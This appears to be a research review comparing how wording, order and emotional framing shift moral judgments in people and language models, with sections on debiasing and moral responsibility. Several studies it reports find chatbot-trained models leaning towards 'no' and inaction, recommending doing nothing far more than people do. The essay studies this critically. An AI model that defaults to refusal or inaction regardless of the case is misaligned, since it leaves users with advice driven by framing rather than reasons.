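In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) began by giving the same 22 cases to four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 13 of the cases were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than people and usually endorsed doing nothing.

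A preference for doing nothing is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", since answering "no" to "Should I act?" satisfies both. Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 participants, separated the two preferences by rewording the questions. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. A judge with an omission bias favours staying, so it answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. A judge with a bias towards "no" gives that answer both times, so it favours staying in one version and leaving in the other.

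In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, this kind of rewording produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, reported GPT-4o as an exception to the models' lean towards "no".

Cheung and colleagues also varied which option required action. In one version, the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so you can help by staying where you are. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time, on average, when it required doing nothing.

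Caution may explain part of the models' omission bias. Cheung and colleagues asked the models either to imitate a person making the decision or to advise one. An adviser who knows only a few sentences about someone's life has some reason not to recommend drastic changes. But caution can't explain the yes–no bias, because answering "no" sometimes means recommending the drastic option.

The human figure of 4.6 points is an average in which opposite leanings cancel out, so individual people may have larger yes–no gaps.

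The likely origin of the models' biases suggests that they differ in kind from people's. Dolan describes a fourth experiment with three versions of Llama 3.1. Only the version that Meta had trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The other two were the version without that training and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million answers from people in psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to behave as chatbots. If so, the models didn't simply absorb them from human writing. However, the experiment covers only one family of models.

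### Why a model answers "no"

A model may keep answering "no" because it favors the word itself, because it favors the second option, where "no" usually appears, or because it tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by giving 1.35 million prompts to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The prompts used 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues, each with one option that broke a moral rule or harmed someone for the greater good.

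Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model chooses this option when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the probability that it does so when "no" endorses it. The bias is

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

*b* is 0 for a model that ignores the wording and −1 for one that always answers "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, *b* was −0.91 when "yes" came before "no" on the page. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to the position. Printing "no" first reverses the effect of position but not of the word, so the apparent bias falls by almost half, to −0.49, though the model still strongly favours "no".

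GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a *b* of only −0.08, which could be due to chance, so a researcher who only reworded the questions would call it consistent. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" and balanced their order, Luna tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on the same scale. It tended to agree both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed the same action. When the labels are "yes" and "no", a bias towards the word "no" probably hides this tendency.

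Huang tested no new human participants, so the experiment can't show whether people have the same separate tendencies. It does suggest that the models' views are steadier than their one-word answers. When the models rated the options on differently worded scales, the results typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models also stated decisions in their own words, and a second model classified these statements. The classifications agreed closely with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87).

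Much of the yes–no bias may therefore arise when a model turns a fairly stable view into a one-word answer, rather than from a change in the view itself. This matters for reasons-responsiveness, because recognising the reasons but misreporting the conclusion is a different fault from failing to recognise them. Either fault misleads a user who sees only the one-word answer.

### The order of evidence in criminal cases

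The best-matched comparison of order effects is *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), which repeated an experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025). Wojciechowski and colleagues had given 120 people in Poland simplified versions of six real criminal cases. The participants included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. Each case began with the charge, followed by a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, in either order. Participants rated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half the trials, they also gave a rating after the first block.

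GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each judged these cases 720 times, compared with the 715 final ratings that people had given. The table gives the average final rating.

| Last evidence and procedure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating last, final rating only | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Exonerating last, with interim rating | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Incriminating last, final rating only | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
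| Incriminating last, with interim rating | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

All three groups showed a recency effect. Averaged over the two procedures, putting the incriminating evidence last raised ratings by 1.3 points in people, 1.5 in GPT-4o and 0.4 in GPT-5.2. By the rules of probability, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in either order.

On a standardised measure, GPT-5.2 looks slightly more sensitive to order than people, even though its ratings moved a third as far, because its ratings of any one case vary less. The published test statistics imply that order explained about 7% of the variation in people's ratings that remained after accounting for the experiment's other factors, compared with 37% for GPT-4o and 9% for GPT-5.2.

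In people, the interim rating strengthened the influence of whatever evidence came last. Their final ratings fell by 0.5 points when that evidence was exonerating and rose by 0.4 when it was incriminating. GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders, by 0.7 and 1.3 points respectively. GPT-5.2's ratings barely changed when the exonerating evidence came last and rose by 0.3 points when the incriminating evidence did.

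Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may be anchoring on their own earlier output. That could explain why GPT-4o gave higher final ratings after it had rated the incriminating block on its own. It doesn't explain the larger rise in the other order, where the interim rating followed exonerating evidence and anchoring should have pulled the final rating down. Asking the model an unrelated question between the blocks would show whether the interim judgment or the extra step raises the ratings.

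Several differences between the two experiments make the comparison less exact. The participants read Polish, while the models read an English translation. People judged several cases in succession and could get tired, while each model trial started afresh. The models also had to reply with only a number. Most importantly for the parity argument, both groups judged whether a defendant had committed a crime, which is a question of fact. The order of evidence could affect moral judgments in the same way, and Tennant and colleagues did find a recency effect in models' moral advice, but Bessis and colleagues didn't test moral judgments in either group.

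### Whether the man or the woman comes first

In another comparison, order seemed to have a large effect on models but none on people. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o a task that Cao and colleagues gave people in 2019. A man and a woman have both done something typical of a job, such as extinguishing a fire. Person X then says the man is more likely than the woman to be a firefighter. X is relying on a *base rate*, the fact that most firefighters are men. Participants rate X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, and the researchers average the four ratings.

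One experiment used cases about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, and collected answers from 604 people and 630 answers from each model. The text introduced either the man or the woman first. This order explained about 12% of the variation in Claude's ratings, about 27% in GPT-4o's and 0.2% in people's, which was not statistically significant. The size and direction of the models' shifts depended heavily on the job.

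These percentages exaggerate the difference, for the same reason as in the criminal cases. People's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, while GPT-4o's standard deviation ranged from 0.35 to 1.03 points, depending on the job. When the published statistics are used to convert the shifts back to points on the scale, the typical shift for a given job, ignoring direction, was about 0.2 points in people, 0.65 in Claude and 0.95 in GPT-4o. The models therefore shifted roughly three to five times as much as people, not a hundred times. Chance alone would produce a shift of about 0.2 points in human samples of this size, so people may not have shifted at all, though a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.

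The result didn't hold for every job. When X made the same claim about a doctor, order had no significant effect on 199 people or on either model's 210 answers. This is weak evidence that Claude is consistent, because it gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales 99.5% of the time, which left its ratings almost no room to shift.

In a further experiment, order affected people too. The 294 participants and the two models estimated the chance that a man or woman who had performed surgery was a doctor rather than a nurse. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, either before or after the main estimates. Vitali and Banaji measured the effect of this order with a *rank-biserial correlation*, which is 0 if answers from one order are as likely to be higher as lower than answers from the other, and 1 if they are always higher. It was 0.33 in people, 0.54 in GPT-4o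 and 0.74 in Claude. But Claude's estimates changed little. They were all 100% in one order and had a median of 95% in the other.

Vitali and Banaji were mainly interested in another inconsistency, that of condemning others for a kind of reasoning we use ourselves. In their final experiment, people and models estimated whether the man or the woman at an airline was the pilot, and generally used base rates that favoured the man. They then judged Person X for using a base rate about doctors. Both people and models condemned X, and the models did so more harshly. People's median ratings of X were 3 to 4 on the four scales, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. This may not be hypocrisy, because a judge might suspect that X is prejudiced rather than good at statistics.

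GPT-4o condemned X but gave X almost as much money as it gave someone who called the man and woman equally likely to be the doctor. When it could share up to 30 imaginary cents, it gave X about 14 and the other person about 15. Claude gave X nothing and the other person 15 cents. People, who were sharing real money, also gave X significantly less. If GPT-4o's low ratings expressed a real judgment, its failure to act on them would be a problem of reactivity (acting on reasons) rather than receptivity (recognising them). But nobody was going to receive the money, so a model had little reason to treat the choice as an action.

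### Emotional cues

The disgust experiments tested whether a judge's own feelings affect her verdict. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) instead changed the feelings of the person being judged. They used 4,678 short descriptions of everyday conduct that people disagree about morally, such as buying a pedigree puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 wrote two new versions of each description, each beginning with a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated all three versions separately, from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable). Four people rated all three versions of 100 descriptions.

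| Judge | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Person 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Person 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| Person 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
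| Person 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts found in models. The four people did not shift in a common direction, but some of them shifted considerably. With a negative emotion, Person 4's average rating changed more than any model's except Qwen 3 8B's. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted less than Person 2 with either kind of emotion. If the right comparison is between one model and one person, these results show that some small models are unusually easy to influence, at least compared with these four people, but not that the best models are less consistent than people.

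The experiment's most striking figure, reversals in up to 20% of cases, has no human counterpart because no people rated the claims involved. The figure comes from another dataset, made up of groups of four similar claims about what someone deserves. Two claims in each group are reasonable, such as expecting your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday, and two are unreasonable, such as expecting dinner because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when the emotional versions of the unreasonable claims were rated higher on average than the emotional versions of the reasonable ones. This happened in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B with negative emotions, but in 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1.

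The added emotions may well be morally relevant, too. Remorse suggests that someone recognises she may have done wrong, and many people judge her less harshly for it. Someone who feels joy while cutting her daughter off from the internet may seem callous. On average, remorse raised the models' ratings and relief lowered them, which makes sense if the models treated the emotions as evidence about the narrator's attitude. A fixed tendency to reward pleasant words and penalise unpleasant ones would have produced the opposite. Some of the shifts may therefore be responses to morally relevant information, which a model that never shifted might be missing.

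### Missing a difference that matters

A judge can fail by treating different cases alike as well as by treating like cases differently. A model can treat different cases alike even when its ratings agree with people's average ratings. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. The model ranked the scenarios much as people did, but many of the differences were as obvious as the one between yelling at a server and seriously harming someone. A model could achieve a high correlation by recognising the general type of each act and still miss a small change that makes a familiar act acceptable.

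*A moral Turing test* compared 30 people with two versions of GPT-3.5 and reports that the models, like the people, judged "personal" dilemmas such as Push differently from "impersonal" ones such as Switch. The paper calls this a framing effect, although the two kinds of dilemma describe different acts.

In the experiments on Person X, people rated X's claim about doctors 2.3 out of 7 on average, but rated the same claim about butchers, firefighters and construction workers 3.5 to 3.8. They had good reason to, because men outnumber women by more in those three jobs than among doctors, which makes the claim more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet largely did not make this distinction. It rated the claim 1.0 for doctors and 1.1 for butchers, though it was somewhat more lenient about construction workers (1.5) and firefighters (2.4). GPT-4o distinguished doctors from the others more clearly, but rated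 the claim about firefighters more harshly than the one about butchers, for no obvious reason.

Claude's ratings for doctors were perfectly stable under a change of order, yet this stability seems to come from condemning almost any such claim. Huang uses a simple model to separate robustness of this kind, called *saturation*, from real resistance to wording. Let θ be the judge's underlying view of an option, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). A change in wording pushes this view up or down by *m*, and *s* measures how gradually the judge moves from rejecting options to accepting them as its view becomes more favourable. The probabilities of accepting the option under the two wordings are

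*p*₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + *m*)/*s*)) and *p*₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *m*)/*s*)).

Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. If the judge only slightly favours an option, with θ at 0.1, it accepts the option 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If it strongly favours the option, with θ at 0.8, it accepts it more than 99% of the time under both. The wording shifts the judge's preference by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the acceptance rate barely changes.

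Comparisons between people and models therefore depend on the choice of cases. A model with strong views about cases that divide people will look more consistent than they do, even if wording influences its underlying view just as much, and it will look less consistent if the cases are close calls for it but not for people. None of the comparisons with people described above used cases that were equally difficult for people and models.

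### Why the general comparison is still open

These results support Wasson and colleagues, who consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people. The answer depends on the change and on the model. GPT-5.2 was steadier than people when the order of evidence changed, while the older chatbots were less steady than people on "yes" or "no" questions. Wasson and colleagues used a different test, in which they asked which of two wrongs was worse and then repeated the same pairs in reverse order. None of these experiments gave that test to both people and models.

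The human data are also too limited to judge individuals, because the only experiment described here that reports results for each person had four participants. A better experiment would give each person and each model both versions of every case and repeat some cases unchanged, with a delay between sessions for the people. The choice of models would also matter, because the newest model compared with people here is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

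The table gives raw shifts where the published results allow it.

| What changed | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether "yes" or "no" endorses the act (Cheung and colleagues) | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points | Larger in models |
| Whether the altruistic option requires action (Cheung and colleagues) | About 0 points | About 49 points on average | Absent in people in everyday dilemmas; larger in models |
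| Order of evidence, 1–10 scale (Bessis and colleagues) | 1.3 | GPT-4o 1.5; GPT-5.2 0.4 | Similar in GPT-4o; smaller in GPT-5.2 |
| Adding an interim rating (Bessis and colleagues) | Strengthens the latest evidence | Raises GPT-4o's guilt ratings in both orders | Different in kind |
| Man or woman first, three jobs, 1–7 scale (Vitali and Banaji) | About 0.2, no more than chance | Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.65; GPT-4o about 0.95 | Larger in models; not detected in people |
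| Man or woman first, doctors (Vitali and Banaji) | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not detected in either group |
| Narrator's emotion, 1–7 scale (Saim and Jiang) | Shifts of 0.05 to 0.85, in no common direction | Shifts of 0.12 to 1.21 | Larger in some small models; similar or smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash |

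## Attempts to reduce the effects by expertise, reflection and training

Neither training in philosophy nor a short period of reflection has reliably reduced order and framing effects in people. Researchers have had more success with language models, but their most effective methods combine or alter a model's answers from outside, which doesn't show that the model can notice when two of its answers conflict. This matters because two judges may be equally inconsistent even though only one of them can find and correct its mistakes.

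### Philosophers as experts

Some philosophers answer the experiments on order and wording with the *expertise defence*. They argue that professional philosophers are experts at judging imaginary cases, as mathematicians are experts at mathematics, so findings about untrained people don't apply to them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment tested this defence under conditions that favoured it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They chose cases so famous that experts could guess what came next.

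Every participant judged Switch and one other trolley case, in random order. The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Participants then answered the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem described the outcomes as lives saved, and the other described them as deaths.

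Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and showed them the question only after a 15-second delay. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other participants.

Order and wording affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers. Across both groups, 24% of people rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did. In the first disaster problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the text mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

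Reflection reduced none of these effects, although it changed people's judgments. In the reflective group, 39% rated their two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the control group. Thinking for longer apparently led people to distinguish the cases more often, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much.

Order effects were also no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who were familiar with the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, or the 20% who claimed expertise. Among professors who specialised in ethics, order changed the share who rated the two trolley cases the same by 30 percentage points (26% against 56%), compared with 10 points among the other philosophers. That gap may be due to chance, since it is one of many comparisons. The results weaken Rini's suggestion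 that only philosophers without settled views change their judgments, though people may be wrong about how settled their views are.

The experiment also provides evidence against the idea that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they did, wording should have had the same effect in the second disaster problem as in the first. Instead, choices in the second problem moved towards those that other people had made under the opposite wording. This suggests that people's first answers influenced their second.

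In 2012, the order of the cases seemed to change philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect by 16 percentage points, but the new study did not replicate this. This time 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first, and the margin of error excludes a 16-point effect in the original direction. The new questionnaire differed in several ways, and too few philosophers took the version closest to the old one for a fair comparison. Still, the evidence that order changes the principles people endorse as well as their verdicts is now weaker, which makes it easier to explain the shift in Switch ratings as something people learn from the first case.

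Fifteen seconds is little time to reconsider a moral problem. A bigger limitation is that participants could not compare their verdicts with those they would have given in the other order, so the reflective group had to guess which features of the presentation might be influencing them.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on expert ethicists and laypeople. In their scenario Focus, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, which will divert it towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version saying that the fisherman would be killed.

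Pooled across the five scenarios, framing shifted the ratings of both groups. The shift was smaller in the ethicists, but the difference could be due to chance. A version of the disease problem had the largest effect and was the only scenario that clearly affected the ethicists on its own. Focus clearly affected only the laypeople, and Wiegmann acknowledged in the discussion below the article that this result would not survive a correction for multiple tests. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that ethicists may have a real advantage on some biases, but that only experiments can show which ones. This greatly weakens the expertise defence, which was meant to make such experiments unnecessary.

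Cushman and Greene reported that people sometimes reject an influence on their judgment once they notice it. But neither experiment showed participants two of their own conflicting answers to find out how often this happens or whether the correction lasts.

### Instructions and reasoning in models

Instructions to think can reduce a bias in models or make it worse, depending on what the model has to think about. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested this with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions that reverse what happens if the agent does nothing. In one version of a dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend will put it out of its misery only if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should be put down will answer "yes" to telling him and "no" to stopping him, and someone who disagrees will give the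 opposite answers. A model that answers "no" to both chooses inaction each time, although the friend kills the deer only in the second version.

Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. With no special instructions, eight models showed omission bias in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but the highest rate of action bias, 23%, so it was still unstable. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only dilemmas that a model answered differently when it took on different philosophical outlooks.

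They then tried four prompts. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering, or to state a moral principle and then apply it, lowered omission bias on average. Both prompts also made pairs of answers more consistent, but they increased action bias. Asking the model to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma, made omission bias worse. The last two prompts resemble the instructions that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave their reflective group.

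Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model commits to inaction too early, it then uses its reasoning to justify that answer. This explains the failure of prompts to argue the opposite better than the failure of prompts to imagine the reversed version, because a model given the latter may not yet have committed to an answer. Their measure can't separate omission bias from yes–no bias, because "no" always means inaction, so the successful prompts may have reduced either one.

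Hwang, Kim and colleagues found in *Framing Matters* (2026) that instructions could backfire badly. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to emphasise particular values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make one option more vivid. Emphasising values flipped 36% to 47% of decisions in three small models, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. Some of the rewrites that emphasised values may have changed more than the wording, since calling "a post with harmful ideology" "a contested idea raising an open debate" arguably describes it as less harmful.

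Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the overall flip rate from 22–32% to 51–53%. That is close to the rate for random answers, so the instruction may have made the models' answers more random rather than more sensitive to framing. Asking for reasoning first also increased flips, in contrast to Lee and colleagues' result for omission bias.

Larger and newer models may have less to gain from reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, each model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Reasoning seemed to help more when the characters' demographic details changed. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts varied in three of ten such sets without reasoning and in one with it. Each test had only ten items, so these differences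 could easily be due to chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found far more instability when reasoning models judged long personal stories.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found no significant effect of emotional stories on the decisions of o3-mini or DeepSeek R1, but the margins of error were about ten points either way.

### Judging in both orders

The simplest way to remove an order effect is to ask the question in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model picks an option with probability *p*₁ when it comes first and *p*₂ when it comes second. The averaged score is

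*s* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2.

If *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.3, the score is 0.6, whichever order the user chose. Averaging guarantees consistency across orders, but the score may contain very little information. A model that always picks the first option has *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₂ = 0, so every option scores 0.5. Averaging also doesn't remove biases that are the same in both orders, such as a tendency to prefer inaction.

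A stricter method accepts a verdict only if the model gives it in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested two models this way on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. The smaller model gave no stable preference for 33.5% of the pairs, and the larger one for 10.7%. On the remaining pairs, the smaller model agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time and the larger one 80.4%. The larger model was much more consistent, but hardly more accurate when it gave a stable preference. Recording ties at least shows where a model has no stable preference, which a single answer in one order would hide.

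### Steering and training

Hwang and colleagues changed the model's internal processing instead. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Their method, VALIGN, begins with an instruction to set aside urgency and vividness and rely on core values. It then alters a hidden state **h** in two steps:

**h**′ = (**h** + α**w**) − Σᵢ [(**h** + α**w**) · **v**ᵢ] **v**ᵢ.

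The direction **w** comes from the hidden state that the model produces when asked what values guide its decisions, and α sets how strongly to push towards it. The four directions **v**ᵢ are those along which hidden states move most when a description becomes more vivid or stresses a different time horizon. The sum removes the components of **h** along these four directions. If a new wording changed **h** only in those directions, both wordings would then give the same hidden state at that point in the model.

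VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral 7B. Most of the benefit for time horizons came from removing directions that the researchers had identified in advance. Without that step, changing the time horizon flipped 45.6% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30.2% with no treatment. Value-laden wording is a better test of how VALIGN handles new framings, because the researchers did not use it to choose the directions. VALIGN reduced the flip rate for this wording from 39.9% to 12.8% in Llama but only from 36.3% to 31.5% in Mistral.

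VALIGN leaves the model's training unchanged, whereas De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind retrained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding it for arguing well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and then judged every pair in both orders, with conflicting judgments counted as ties. Training then made the model more likely to give answers like the winners.

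The table compares the original model with the retrained one, and with the original model given four hand-picked examples of good answers in its prompt.

| Measure | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | With four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reordered, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
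| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | No comparable result |

Retraining more than halved the order flips but did not improve the other measures. Some of the drop may reflect less random variation, because the researchers sampled answers at temperature 0.7, and a model that puts more probability on one answer varies less from run to run. Even four arbitrary examples lowered the flip rate to 4.3%. The retrained model was also more stable only when giving verdicts. When it judged other people's arguments, it reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

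De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent without its moral judgment improving. Their results also show that consistency involves more than one skill. Retraining barely changed the tendency to side with whichever party to a quarrel is narrating, which makes a model contradict itself about who was right. The researchers trained only one size of model, so larger ones might respond differently.

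### Correcting answers and noticing conflicts

When software averages two answers, the model never receives both, so it doesn't reconcile them. VALIGN likewise relies on people to compare the two wordings and decide that the difference shouldn't matter. Both methods can make a model's advice more reliable, just as requiring two doctors to agree can make a hospital more reliable without making either doctor better. But they are poor evidence that the model recognises which features of a case are reasons.

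Retraining comes closer because it makes a lasting change to the model itself. The training procedure still relied on running each comparison twice to detect conflicts, and it discarded the contradictory results. Of the methods tested here, asking a model to imagine the reversed dilemma is closest to asking it to check itself, and that prompt increased omission bias.

A better experiment would show people and models their own conflicting answers and ask them to keep one, change both, or explain why the cases differ. Researchers could then swap the order of the two answers, since a judge who always keeps the one shown last is still showing an order effect. They could also test new pairs of cases later. A person may remember the correction, but a model that starts a fresh conversation has no access to it unless someone has stored it or retrained the model.

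### Less bias and better decisions

A method that makes a judge more consistent can make its judgments worse. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that forcing models to use a single ethical framework lowered their accuracy on moral questions by 7 percentage points. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models reasoned at almost the same level of moral sophistication about six different dilemmas, while people's level usually varies. This lack of variation clearly doesn't prove good judgment, but the paper goes too far in concluding that such models aren't reasoning about the dilemmas at all, since two arguments can be equally sophisticated and still be based on different facts.

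In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether researchers should be removing these biases. They argue that many biases are shortcuts that work well in ordinary life, and that correcting one requires choosing what should replace it. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit only one. A car biased towards inaction never turns, and they point out that this is not a neutral policy. Such a car would also pass any test for order or wording effects, because it makes the same choice however the case is presented.

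The argument about useful shortcuts is convincing for some framing effects, but not for a preference for the label "(B)". In the discussion of the shark scenario, one reader suggested that people react to the word "killed" because acts described that way are usually wrong. Wiegmann agreed that the reaction might be a good rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong.

A model that answers "no" in both versions of the deer dilemma could become consistent by always favouring the deer's death or by always opposing it, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. Anyone who corrects the model therefore needs to check which verdict the correction favours. Leaving the bias in place is also a choice, and it makes the verdict depend on how the question is worded.

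## Philosophical arguments about inconsistency and responsibility

The leading philosophical accounts of moral responsibility allow a good deal of inconsistency. On most of them, someone who condemns flipping the switch only because she has just judged the Push case is still responsible for her verdict and for acting on it. But none of these accounts sets a limit on how inconsistent a responsible agent can be, and they were written about people. To compare people with models, we have to work out which features of an inconsistency matter.

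### Guidance control

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires *guidance control*. An agent has guidance control when her action comes from her own reasons-responsive *mechanism*. The mechanism is the process that actually produces the action, such as deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold it fixed, imagine that the reasons were different, and ask which reasons the agent would recognise and how she would act. We hold it fixed because someone who acts from a compulsion might respond well to reasons if she were deliberating calmly, but calm deliberation didn't produce her action.

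Requiring an agent to act on every good reason in order to be morally responsible would be too strict. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who recognises a reason not to steal and steals anyway. Under this requirement, his failure to act on that reason would excuse him, which is clearly wrong.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore require only *moderate reasons-responsiveness*. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, quote the definition, which has two parts:

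- **Receptivity:** the agent would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to an observer who knows her values and beliefs.
- **Reactivity:** in at least one possible situation, she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

Requiring a pattern rules out cases where someone recognizes a reason only by luck. Suppose a man sees that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't see that $1,001 or $2,000 is one too. He gets one case right but hasn't understood why the price matters.

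Reactivity is much easier to satisfy. In Coates and Swenson's main example, Marcia is depressed and stays on her couch instead of collecting a friend from the airport as she had promised, though she knows she ought to go. She would get up if her apartment were on fire or if leaving it would win her a million dollars, so she meets the reactivity condition and has some responsibility for breaking her promise. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks reacting in a single possible situation is too little, but his alternative still requires less than a pattern.

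Someone who condemns flipping the switch after judging Push should pass this test easily. If the side track were empty, she would see that nothing counted against turning the trolley, and if ten people were standing on it, she would see a strong reason not to. The order of the cases affected her verdict, but the definition is about which reasons she can recognise and act on, and it doesn't exclude irrelevant influences on her judgment.

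### The situationist challenge

Several experiments suggest that irrelevant factors often strongly influence how people act. Darley and Batson (1973) asked seminary students to walk across campus to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway who seemed to need medical help. Warmke (2022) reports in *Responsibility and Situationism* that 63% of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those in a great hurry.

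Isen and Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers to find, then had an assistant drop papers near each caller. Of those who found a dime, 88% helped pick up the papers, compared with 4% of those who did not. The dime is a better example of an irrelevant factor than the hurry, because a late student has people waiting for him. That is a reason to keep walking, though a weak one when a stranger may be ill.

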